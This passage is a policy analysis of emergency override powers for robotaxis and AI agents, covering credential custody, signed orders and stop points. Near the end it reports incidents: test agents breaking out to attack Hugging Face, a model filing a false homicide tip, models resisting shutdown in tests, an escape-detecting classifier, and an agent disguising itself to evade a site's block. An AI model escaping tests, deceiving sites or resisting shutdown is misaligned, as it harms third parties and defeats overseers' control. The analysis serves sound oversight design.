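Limits on area and duration restrain officials who follow the law, but they don't stop someone who pretends to be an official. Section 38751, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows geofence orders to be sent by "commonly available communication methods", which presumably include ordinary email and text messages. The section doesn't specify how the company should check who sent an order, and the company must finish any check within the two minutes it has to act.

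The set-up period, when a company has 30 business days to give officials what they need to begin sending orders, is the closest thing to a verification step. The company could then give each fire department a password or a private web address. But the section doesn't require officials to use either, and it's unclear whether a company could ignore a genuine order from a captain who had forgotten the password.

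The California DMV also requires manufacturers to certify, before deploying vehicles, that the vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against intrusions and "false vehicle control commands". This helps protect the connection between a company and its cars, but it doesn't protect against an impostor who persuades the company to clear a street, because the company then sends the cars a genuine command.

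### Asking for a badge number

Companies try to verify callers by asking them questions. Waymo asks callers to its emergency hotline for their name and agency, the car's identifier and license plate, and its location, according to the Police Executive Research Forum's *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025). Anyone standing beside the car could answer most of these questions. Knowing the hotline number also proves little, because the Culver City Police Department's *Training Bulletin 2024-07* (2024) prints it, and a January 2026 draft of California's testing rules, the DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), would have companies publish such a number in their plans for first responders.

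Questions meant to verify identity can still delay a real officer. In May 2026 a deputy constable on his way to an apartment explosion in Dallas found an empty Waymo sideways across the street and asked the remote assistant to move it. More than 30 seconds later the assistant reported a problem with the system. The officer offered to move the car himself, but the assistant first asked for his agency and badge number. He got in and drove it out of the way about three and a half minutes after the encounter began, according to KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026). Waymo said other vehicles had been able to pass throughout. The officer argued over the request for his badge number, while an impostor could have answered more quickly by inventing one.

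Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses and phone numbers to hackers posing as police. The hackers had sent "emergency data requests", which American companies may answer without a court order when someone's life is in danger. Some of the requests came from hacked police email accounts. A geofence order is vulnerable to the same fraud because it is urgent, no judge has seen it, and the recipient may have only the sender's address to judge it by.

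Some cities have begun to automate their messages. Austin's dispatch system emails the companies whenever there is a critical fire. It doesn't do this for police calls, which change too quickly, so a lieutenant told the companies to watch an X feed of critical incidents for phrases such as "active shooter". The feed is a reasonable source of warnings but would be a dangerous source of orders, because X accounts can be hijacked. In January 2024, someone took over the SEC's account and announced a decision on bitcoin funds that the agency had not made.

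San Francisco's deputy police chief told PERF that dispatch automatically sends a geofence for certain incidents. The link was apparently incomplete, because in March 2026 city departments were still asking Waymo to connect their notices to its software. *What happens when Atlanta police pull over Waymo vehicles* (Axios, 2026) reports that under Atlanta police procedure, officers closing a road for a long time can either request a geofence or park a patrol car across the entrance. Using a patrol car requires no password but ties up an officer.

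### When vehicle controls reached the wrong hands

Besides impostors, the dangers include people who steal a real credential or find a way around the check. In 2010, a former employee of a Texas dealership disabled more than 100 customers' cars. The dealership had closed his account when it laid him off, but according to Wired, he got in through a colleague's. Some cars wouldn't start, and others sounded their horns until the owners disconnected the batteries. The trouble ended after five days, when the dealership reset every employee's password.

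The 2015 Jeep case exposed a flaw in the vehicles themselves. Security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely disabled the transmission of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway near St. Louis while a Wired journalist, who had agreed to the test, was driving. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Its mobile network partner blocked the route the researchers had used, but owners also had to install new software from a USB drive or have a dealer install it.

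More recent flaws were in companies' websites. In 2024 Sam Curry and three other researchers showed that they could locate, unlock and start millions of Kias, covering most models since 2013. Kia fixed the flaw before they published. In January 2025 Curry and Shubham Shah described how a flaw in a Subaru website for employees let them control the locks and ignition of connected Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan, and see a year of each car's location history. Subaru fixed it within a day of their report.

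Except in the Jeep case, the weak point was an account or a website that could send commands to many cars. A company can repair a website in hours, whereas a recall depends on more than a million owners, but an intruder who gets into the website can reach all those cars at once. Nobody is known to have used the Jeep, Kia or Subaru flaws to hurt anyone, so these cases are good evidence that outsiders can reach vehicle controls, but not of how often criminals will.

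None of the three carmakers had built its system for police, so supporters of an official override could argue that the risk already exists and that their proposal adds little to it. This is partly right for a robotaxi, which must accept some remote instructions to operate. It is less convincing if the proposal lets a new group of people send commands or creates a new system for sending them.

### The record of access built for governments

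The Clipper chip was an earlier attempt to give a government secure access to other people's technology. The Clinton administration proposed it in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting officials with legal authorization decrypt them. The government split each chip's key between two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a branch of the Treasury, so that neither could listen alone. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a user could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

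Dividing the Clipper keys didn't protect against a flaw elsewhere in the design. Nobody is known to have stolen both halves of a key, so the episode isn't evidence against dividing keys. A car owner who wanted to ignore police orders might similarly modify the car instead of attacking the police credentials.

In 2015, when officials again wanted access to encrypted messages, Harold Abelson and 14 other computer security specialists responded with *Keys Under Doormats*. They made three main technical arguments:

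- Secure systems now discard encryption keys soon after use, and guaranteed government access would mean keeping them.
- Every added feature makes a system more complex and can interact with other features in ways that create new flaws.
- Whoever holds the keys to many people's data becomes an attractive target.

The first argument is weak against vehicle overrides, because a car can accept a stop command without anyone storing the keys to old conversations. The other two apply fully. A credential that could stop every robotaxi in a city would be very valuable to a terrorist or a hostile government.

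Intruders can exploit systems built to give authorities access, as they have in phone networks. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used interception software in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. A 1994 law requires American phone companies to make their networks ready for wiretaps. In October 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several of those companies and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and CISA confirmed in November that the hackers had copied some information subject to law enforcement requests.

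An override system has to limit what a single false order can do, as well as detect it. A false order to stop a thousand cars would be obvious within minutes, whereas an intruder in a wiretap system can listen for months unnoticed. The company could then cancel the order and revoke the credential, but it couldn't undo a crash or a ten-minute delay to an ambulance stuck behind a stopped car.

### Four ways to hold the credentials

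Key custody means holding the credentials that make a vehicle or agent accept an override. At present, the company usually holds them, which keeps the number of holders small but leaves officials unable to do anything remotely if the company doesn't respond.

Giving credentials to each police force and fire department would let them act without a phone call. It would also create a very large number of holders. If each of n holders independently has a probability p of losing control of a credential in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise is:

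1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 10,000 holders has a 0.1% chance of having their credentials compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%, and the expected number is ten a year. With 70 holders, the chance of any compromise would be about 7%. These calculations treat compromises as independent. In practice they come in clusters, since one fraudulent email can fool a whole department, but a system with 10,000 holders still isn't safe. Its designers should assume that some credentials are always compromised.

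Agency credentials can still be safer if each one grants very little authority. If a small town's credential can only reroute robotaxis around one block for an hour, a thief who steals it gains less than one who steals a company administrator's credential.

A central exchange would stand between the agencies and the companies. Officials would prove their identity to the exchange once, and it would pass their orders to every company with cars nearby. Police have practical reasons to want this. A Los Angeles commander told PERF that the industry should create "one set of standards and one call center", and San Francisco's deputy chief said her officers would not remember training videos from 50 companies. The Texas Department of Public Safety already lists more than a dozen separate first-responder plans, some for different vehicles from the same company.

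Several organizations are building parts of an exchange. Haas Alert, a Chicago company, sends drivers digital warnings of approaching emergency vehicles, and more than 5,000 agencies have installed its equipment. It has proposed sending the warnings to robotaxis too, but had announced no trial by July 2026, partly because robotaxi companies prefer to rely on sensors in the car (Axios' *Digital emergency alerts could help reroute robotaxis* (2026)). Seattle officials began a pilot to send 911 dispatch data to robotaxis so that they route around closed streets, with Waymo and Zoox as advisers, according to Marketplace's *How do we keep robotaxis from disrupting emergencies* (2025).

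These two projects send information, and the company decides what its cars do with it. RapidSOS, which links devices to 911 centers, goes much further. Its marketing page *Bringing Autonomy and Robotics into Real-time emergency intelligence* offers "authenticated, time-limited control transfer" to verified officials, as well as a remote kill switch. It doesn't name a robotaxi fleet that uses either. An exchange needs much stronger verification for control than for information, because a false fire warning might send passengers on a short detour, while a false use of the kill switch could strand them on a railway crossing.

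RapidSOS advertises connections to more than 23,500 agencies. Connecting everyone through one exchange makes it easier to revoke a stolen credential, but it also makes everyone depend on that exchange. In April 2014, a software fault at a 911 routing center in Colorado cut off emergency calls in parts of seven states for up to six hours, according to the Federal Communications Commission. A city that relied on an exchange would still need the companies' phone numbers in case the exchange failed.

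### Requiring several holders to agree

Under the fourth arrangement, an order takes effect only if several holders approve it. The holders might be a fire department, a police force, the company, a state transport agency and an on-call judge. If any three of the five must approve, a thief needs three credentials, and the system still works when two holders don't answer.

Assume that each holder independently has a 5% chance of compromise over a given period. The chance that at least three of the five are compromised is:

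10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The same calculation gives the chance that enough holders answer in an emergency, if each is reachable 90% of the time.

| Approvals needed from five holders | Chance that thieves hold enough credentials | Chance that enough holders answer |
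|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

Three approvals look like a good compromise, but the numbers depend heavily on whether the holders' credentials and phones fail independently. If all five holders use the same login software, and there is a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes every credential, the risk of misuse rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. In a blackout like San Francisco's, the holders may also all lose phone service at once, when the city needs them. The holders should therefore use different software and have more than one way of communicating.

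The table also leaves out how long approval takes. Even if three people are all reachable, they may need ten minutes to read the order and agree. That is far too slow for a car beside a hydrant, but acceptable for an order to keep robotaxis out of a city for a day. Orders that reach further should need more approvals. One dispatcher should be enough for a block, while an order covering a city or an entire fleet should require perhaps three holders. A general order to stop every car in place may be too dangerous to allow at all, however many people approve it.

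### Signed orders that expire

The company could verify an order more reliably with a digital signature than with a badge number. The dispatcher's computer holds a private key and uses it to calculate the signature from the exact wording of the order. The company checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but can't create them. If someone changes the street or the time in a signed order, the check fails.

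When the fire captain radios for a street to be cleared at noon, the dispatcher could sign an order that covers one block until 1 p.m. and carries its own serial number. The company's software would then make four checks:

1. The signature matches the wording of the order.
2. The fire department's certificate, a signed statement of what its key may be used for, covers this kind of order in this part of the city.
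3. The order has not expired.
4. Nobody has used the serial number before, so the message isn't a copy of an old order.

Software can do all this in less than a second. A thief who copied the order could not use it on another street or after 1 p.m. Stealing the key would let the thief sign new orders, but only within the certificate's limits and only until the certificate expired or the department revoked it. If certificates lasted a day and the thief could not renew them, a stolen key would become useless within a day even if nobody noticed the theft.

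The captain may not have a working computer, so there also has to be a fallback. The simplest is for the company to call the dispatch center back on a number it has on file. This takes time, and whether to wait for the result should depend on which mistake would be worse. Sending robotaxis around a block for no reason delays a few passengers by a few minutes, while ignoring a real order could delay a fire engine. The company should therefore immediately obey an order to avoid a single block and verify it while the cars are moving. It should verify an order before stopping an occupied car on a highway or letting a stranger drive it.

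A signature proves which key approved an order, but it doesn't prove that the emergency is real. On January 13, 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency who was authorized to use the official alert system sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming missile. The correction took 38 minutes. The Federal Communications Commission found that the agency had not required a second person to confirm an alert, and Hawaii then began to require one. An override system also needs a way to cancel an order as quickly as it can be issued, which the Hawaii agency had not prepared.

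### Records that reveal tampering

Officials and companies might each have reasons to alter the record of an order that went wrong, but a log can make such changes hard to hide. Each entry includes a short code, called a hash, calculated from the entry before it. If a company changes the record of an order it received at 12:02, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The company could recalculate every later hash, so it must also regularly send the latest one to a regulator or another outsider, whose copy would not match a rewritten log.

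Such logs can be altered, but outsiders can detect the changes. They would miss an order that nobody entered, such as a favor an officer asked for by phone. Making the cars reject any command without a log entry would largely solve this problem. However, the log would then become a detailed record of where people were and whom police wanted to stop, so the public version should contain hashes and totals rather than names and addresses.

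### Identifiers for AI agents

The fire captain can use the license plate to find out whose robotaxi is blocking the hydrant, but the delivery firm that receives a booking from the resident's shopping agent may see only what looks like an ordinary customer. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as one session of a shopping agent, partly because people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

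Chan and colleagues compare agent identifiers to aircraft registration numbers. An investigator can use a registration number to look up both a particular Boeing 747 and the 747 as a type. The delivery firm could similarly use an agent's identifier to look up the company that runs it, its safety certifications and any earlier incidents. They thought identifiers were most useful for agents that can spend money or contact people, which would include the shopping agent.

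*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Kevin Wei and colleagues, developed the idea by suggesting ways to reverse what an agent has done and to bind its identity to a person or company that is legally answerable for it. If the captain's street was closed, the delivery firm could use the agent's identifier to contact the operator, who could stop the session and cancel the courier.

### Credentials that someone can revoke

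An identifier shows who is responsible for an agent, but a credential determines what the agent can do. If the resident gives the agent their own password, the shop can't block the agent without also blocking the resident. A separate credential avoids this, and might let the agent spend up to $100 on groceries at one shop for an hour. The resident, the shop or the company that issued the credential could revoke it, and the resident could still shop by hand.

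In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues worked out how to do this with the login standards websites already use. The agent would carry proof of its own identity, its user's identity and what the user has authorized it to do. The same year, OpenAI started signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests so that websites could recognise them, and Google introduced a payment protocol in which a signed "mandate" records what the user agreed to buy.

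Revocation is not always immediate. To save time, some services check a credential's signature and expiry time without confirming with the issuer that it is still valid. A credential that lasts an hour could therefore keep working for most of an hour after the resident revoked it. An agent that can move large sums needs either a credential that expires within minutes or a check with the issuer before every payment.

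Thieves can also steal agents' credentials. In August 2025, hackers stole the credentials that connected Drift, an AI chat tool for sales teams, to its customers' accounts on other services. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organizations. Salesloft, which owns Drift, and the software company Salesforce revoked the credentials. This cut off the hackers but also disconnected Drift from Salesforce for legitimate customers. Credentials with narrower permissions would have exposed less data, and separate credentials for each task would have let the companies revoke fewer of them.

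Identifiers help least with agents that don't present them. According to Perez, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If those agents had carried identifiers, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI immediately. But agents that break out of a test environment may well omit their identifiers, and intruders can bypass a website's credential check, so Hugging Face would still have needed its own defenses.

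Shops and banks could refuse every agent without a recognised identifier. This would give companies a strong reason to adopt identifiers, but it could shut out a resident who runs a harmless agent at home, and it would give whoever issues identifiers power over which agents people may use. A single permanent identifier would also reduce privacy, because shops could combine a resident's purchases into a profile. A better design would give the agent a different identifier at each shop. The shop could see which company to call, but only that company would know which customer the agent was working for, unless a court ordered it to disclose the name.

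## What vehicle overrides imply for software agents

An identifier would let a delivery firm look up which company runs the resident's shopping agent, but somebody would still have to stop the agent. The rules for driverless cars are further along, but it makes sense for legislators who want to give officials the power to stop agents to copy them only where stopping an agent is enough like stopping a car.

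### Five overrides and their counterparts

| Vehicle override | Counterpart for an agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping one car | Suspending the agent's account | The user may lose other tasks and files too |
| Geofence order | Barring the agent from a site | The bar usually comes from the site's owner |
| Rerouting | Restricting the agent's tools | The agent may find another way to do the same thing |
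| Taking over the driving | A person assuming the session | The user can often do this without help |
| Halting a fleet | Stopping the model | Other companies' products stop as well |

Stopping a robotaxi interrupts one trip, but suspending a user's account may also interrupt unrelated tasks, such as a half-finished tax return or an agent's search for flight prices. Ending a single session is closer to stopping the car.

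A company can also intervene in a single action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts a model's actions into categories) that checks whether a model is trying to escape a test environment. If it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A car that brakes for an obstacle and then contacts its remote assistant works similarly. But the classifier can catch only behaviour it recognises.

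Restricting an agent's tools lets it continue the task in a reduced form. Perez calls this a soft stop, whereas a hard stop revokes the agent's identity and all its permissions. If the shopping agent can browse but not pay, it can still fill a basket and leave the resident to approve the purchase.

Taking over from a software agent is easier than taking over from a car. The owner of a car without a steering wheel can't drive it, but a user whose agent is placing an order can open the shop's website and finish it by hand. An official would rarely need to take over the session, so it makes sense to reserve this override for the user or someone the user has chosen.

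Stopping a model affects far more people than halting one robotaxi company's fleet, because many companies may have built products on the model. H.R. 9917 would therefore allow milder measures, such as throttling a model's capabilities or limiting access to it, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

### Six places to stop a shopping agent

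Suppose a company hosts the resident's agent, and the fire captain closes the street while the agent is still shopping. Someone could stop the order at any of six points.

The model provider can stop an agent by refusing to answer its requests. But the provider may know only which agent company is sending the requests, not which customer each one concerns. If that company has 50,000 customers, cutting off its account to stop one grocery delivery would also disable the agents of the other 49,999.

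The company that runs the agent software can intervene much more precisely. It can end only the affected session, and it has a record of whether the agent has already paid.

Either the resident or the shop can cancel the agent's access to the resident's shop account without help from any AI company. This is simplest if the agent has its own credential. Cancelling access prevents more purchases at that shop but leaves earlier orders in place, and the agent may try another shop.

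The resident's bank or the card network can decline the payment. But a bank generally sees the name of the shop and the amount, not the delivery address, so it can't tell that the groceries are going to a closed street.

The cloud company that rents out the server can switch it off, but this would probably interrupt other customers' tasks and might stop the resident's order between payment and confirmation.

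The shop is the last point at which the order can be stopped, and it knows the delivery address. It can refuse the order, or cancel and refund it. If the courier has already left, the shop can ask the delivery firm to recall them.

### The same agent on a home computer

If the resident has downloaded a model and runs the agent on a computer in the apartment, half of these points change.

| Stop point | Agent hosted by a company | Agent with a downloaded model |
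|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Can refuse requests | Has no control after the download |
| Agent software | The company can end the session | The user can close the program |
| Login | The user or the shop can cancel access | Same |
| Payment network | The bank can decline the payment | Same |
| Cloud host | Can switch off the server | Not involved, since the program runs on the user's computer |
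| Site | Can refuse or cancel the order | Same |

Businesses that an agent has to deal with can still stop it by blocking its login, its payment or its access to their sites. These blocks offer less protection against an agent that posts messages or probes websites, since it may not need an account or any money. An internet provider could cut the connection, but that would take the whole household offline.

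The resident, who is at work, may be able to shut the agent down remotely. Fire crews who cut the building's electricity could also stop the agent without knowing that it existed or whether it had just made a payment.

Some agents fall between these two cases. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's computer and has a built-in assistant that can shop. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to a court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Perplexity could therefore stop the assistant by withholding those instructions.

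### Amazon's attempt to bar an agent

The best-known attempt to bar an agent from a site also involved Comet. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet shopping in its store disguised as Google Chrome, according to the cease-and-desist letter that Amazon (2025) later sent to Perplexity. Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Within a day, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past the block, according to Amazon's complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

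Amazon also tried suspending the accounts of customers who used the agent, but then reversed that decision. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* suggests that acting against users may be the more legally appropriate remedy, because Amazon's terms on agents bind its customers and not Perplexity. But suspending a customer's account also stops that customer from shopping without the agent.

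Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet in November 2025. It compared Comet to a trespasser, arguing that using "code rather than a lockpick makes it no less unlawful", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that undermined its advertising. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. The order barred Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store but was on hold by early April, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

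On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, or its California equivalent. The court reasoned that when a customer sends the agent to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how the federal law applies to AI agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on September 10 the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out.

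*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon had just blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment details.

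The dispute shows that courts are too slow to keep an agent off a site in an emergency, although it is about commerce and doesn't decide what a court would do in one. Amazon first contacted Perplexity in August 2025 and didn't get an injunction until seven months later. A technical block is much quicker, but if Amazon's account is right, a determined company can get around it within a day.

If the user is the one who enters the store, officials may not know whether to send an emergency order to the user or the agent's company. Section 38751 avoids this problem for robotaxis by placing the duty on the manufacturer, and an emergency law on agents would need to be equally explicit.

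A notice that software agents can ignore does not replace a legal duty to comply. Amazon has used robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, to exclude several OpenAI programs. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding and that the programs can ignore it. Similarly, a geofence order would be of little use to a fire captain if robotaxi companies were free to ignore it.

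Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out, since they bypass its advertising. A law that gave websites a general right to expel agents in the name of safety could protect the websites' sales. An official should therefore issue any emergency ban on agents and state what the emergency is, while courts continue to settle ordinary disputes over access.

### Location, borders and copies

A car is in one place, and a fire captain has authority there. The shopping agent might have a user in San Francisco, a server in Virginia and an operator in Ireland, so a map of the fire doesn't show where to stop it. The map does apply to the delivery address. Sending the geofence message to delivery firms as well as robotaxi companies would keep couriers off the street, whether a person or an agent had placed the order.

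One government's shutdown order can have too little effect abroad or too much. The British government rejected a shutdown power partly because a model blocked in Britain could keep running abroad. The US directive of June 2026, by contrast, cut off users in every country. A site can block an agent running anywhere in the world, but only from accessing that site.

A partial stop also achieves less with software than with vehicles, because software can be copied. If nine in ten robotaxis obey a geofence order, the captain has far fewer cars to move. But if 10,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model and 99% of them delete it when the government asks, the other 100 people can still make more copies.

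Failing to delete every copy of a model matters less when each copy does a little harm on its own. If a faulty shopping agent orders too many olives, deleting 99% of the copies removes about 99% of the problem. Incomplete deletion matters much more in a deliberate attack, because the attacker is the least likely to delete the model.

Hosted agents can also multiply quickly, but the company hosting them can stop them all at once. If OpenAI had known what was happening in its July test, it could have stopped the roughly 1,200 agents far more easily than a city could tow 1,200 cars.

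### Stopping halfway through a task

Stopping halfway is a problem for both cars and agents, but cars have a standard fallback, the minimal risk condition. Nobody has defined an equivalent that would suit every agent, because the safe place to stop depends on what the agent has just done.

If the shopping agent hasn't paid, it can stop immediately. If it has paid but not recorded the payment, it should record it before stopping. Once it has booked the courier, the company should cancel the booking or give the resident a way to do so. A rule that every agent must freeze within a second would leave the payment unrecorded in the second case and the courier still booked in the third.

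Software engineers already have partial solutions. A database can treat several changes as one transaction and undo them all if the program stops partway through. This is difficult when the shop, the bank and the courier each have their own database. Many payment services therefore let a program attach a unique code to each payment request. If the agent restarts and resends the request with the same code, the service recognises the repeat and doesn't charge the resident twice.

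A stop order for a software agent should usually tell the company to block new actions at once, then finish or reverse the current one, much like telling a car to pull over when it is safe. The person giving the order also needs to be able to choose an immediate stop, because if an agent is breaking into a hospital's systems, finishing the current action could cause the harm.

In Germany, a technical supervisor who deactivates a car's automated driving must contact the passengers. A company that stops an agent could similarly be required to tell the user what the agent had completed. If the agent was ordering groceries, for example, the user would then know whether to buy them on the way home.

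### Who noticed, and how soon

Anyone on the street can see a robotaxi blocking a hydrant, and the car usually has a company's name on the side. An agent's mistakes may be visible only in computer records, and the people who see them may not know whose agent made them.

In July 2026, Hugging Face found that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Its staff detected and investigated the intrusion largely with the company's own AI tools and found no evidence of tampering with its public models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the break-in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,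 companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI had the right and the means to stop its own agents, but it was Hugging Face that noticed the attack, and it needed no authority over the agents to shut them out. This is good evidence that potential victims should be free to defend themselves immediately, even if many would also need outside help.

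An emergency telephone line like the one in section 38751 wouldn't have helped much, because Hugging Face didn't know which company to call. A shared contact point might have helped by passing Hugging Face's evidence to all the large developers, so that each could check its own records for a match.

In the other case, nobody stopped the agent. On July 18, during an Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this on October 9, along with other unintended actions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, among other things, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

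A spam filter caught an AI model's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They also wanted AI companies to "take all appropriate steps necessary" to restrict their models, TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* reported. The harm was small only because of the filter, which the police presumably had for other reasons. The power to stop the agent within two minutes would not have helped, because Anthropic took weeks to notice the incident.

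Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. The restriction was well chosen because it left customers' services running and had a condition for ending it. But Anthropic also decides when it has met that condition.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find four cases of models reaching the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person reading one transcript a minute without a break would need more than 900 years to read them all, so companies have to rely on automated monitors for most of the work. In at least one of these cases, a model attacked a real company's website after a configuration error had connected the model to the internet.

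Some AI models have also resisted shutdown in tests. Perez concludes that the law should rely on limits set in advance and on outside controls that work without the agent's cooperation. The bank's power to decline a payment is one such control.

### Which vehicle rules carry over

The requirement for a reachable human carries over from vehicles to software agents, as long as the person an official reaches in an emergency can stop the agent and has a duty to act. Amazon reached Perplexity's chief business officer and later its chief executive, but neither gave Amazon what it wanted.

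The 30-second limit is harder to apply to small developers. Having someone answer calls around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. A large AI company can easily afford that, but a student who publishes a free shopping agent can't. The law could require round-the-clock cover only from companies with many users, or let small developers share a call center that can suspend their agents.

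A stated duration also works for orders overriding software agents, though it suits some dangers better than others. A fire will go out, so an order keeping couriers off the street can expire, but a model with a dangerous fault will be just as dangerous an hour later. The official should be able to renew an order against a faulty model, but only with fresh evidence.

Of the limits on vehicle overrides, limited scope carries over best to software agents, but officials would have to define it by session, account, tool or model instead of by street. They should begin with the narrowest stop that would work. For a grocery order, that means cancelling one delivery. For an agent attacking hospitals, it could mean suspending an account, or the whole model if the same fault affects every user.

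Another vehicle rule worth copying, though it isn't an override, is that a Level 4 car drives only within set conditions. Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 a list of forbidden actions that didn't include submitting a form. A list of permitted actions would have excluded form submission by default, but it would also have made the agent less useful in new situations.

The two-minute deadline for vehicles doesn't suit software agents, because it allows time for people to read a message and for cars to find a way out. An agent that places an order every 20 seconds could place six more in that time. Companies that host agents should be able to block new actions within seconds of verifying an override order, and then take longer to deal with unfinished ones.

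The law for AI agents should not copy section 38751's list of who may give orders. A dispatcher can judge whether a street needs to be clear but has no special knowledge of whether an AI agent is malfunctioning. Giving every dispatcher the power to suspend agents would create thousands of credentials that could be stolen, and it would rarely help at a fire. The dispatcher needs a quick way to tell delivery firms that the street is closed.
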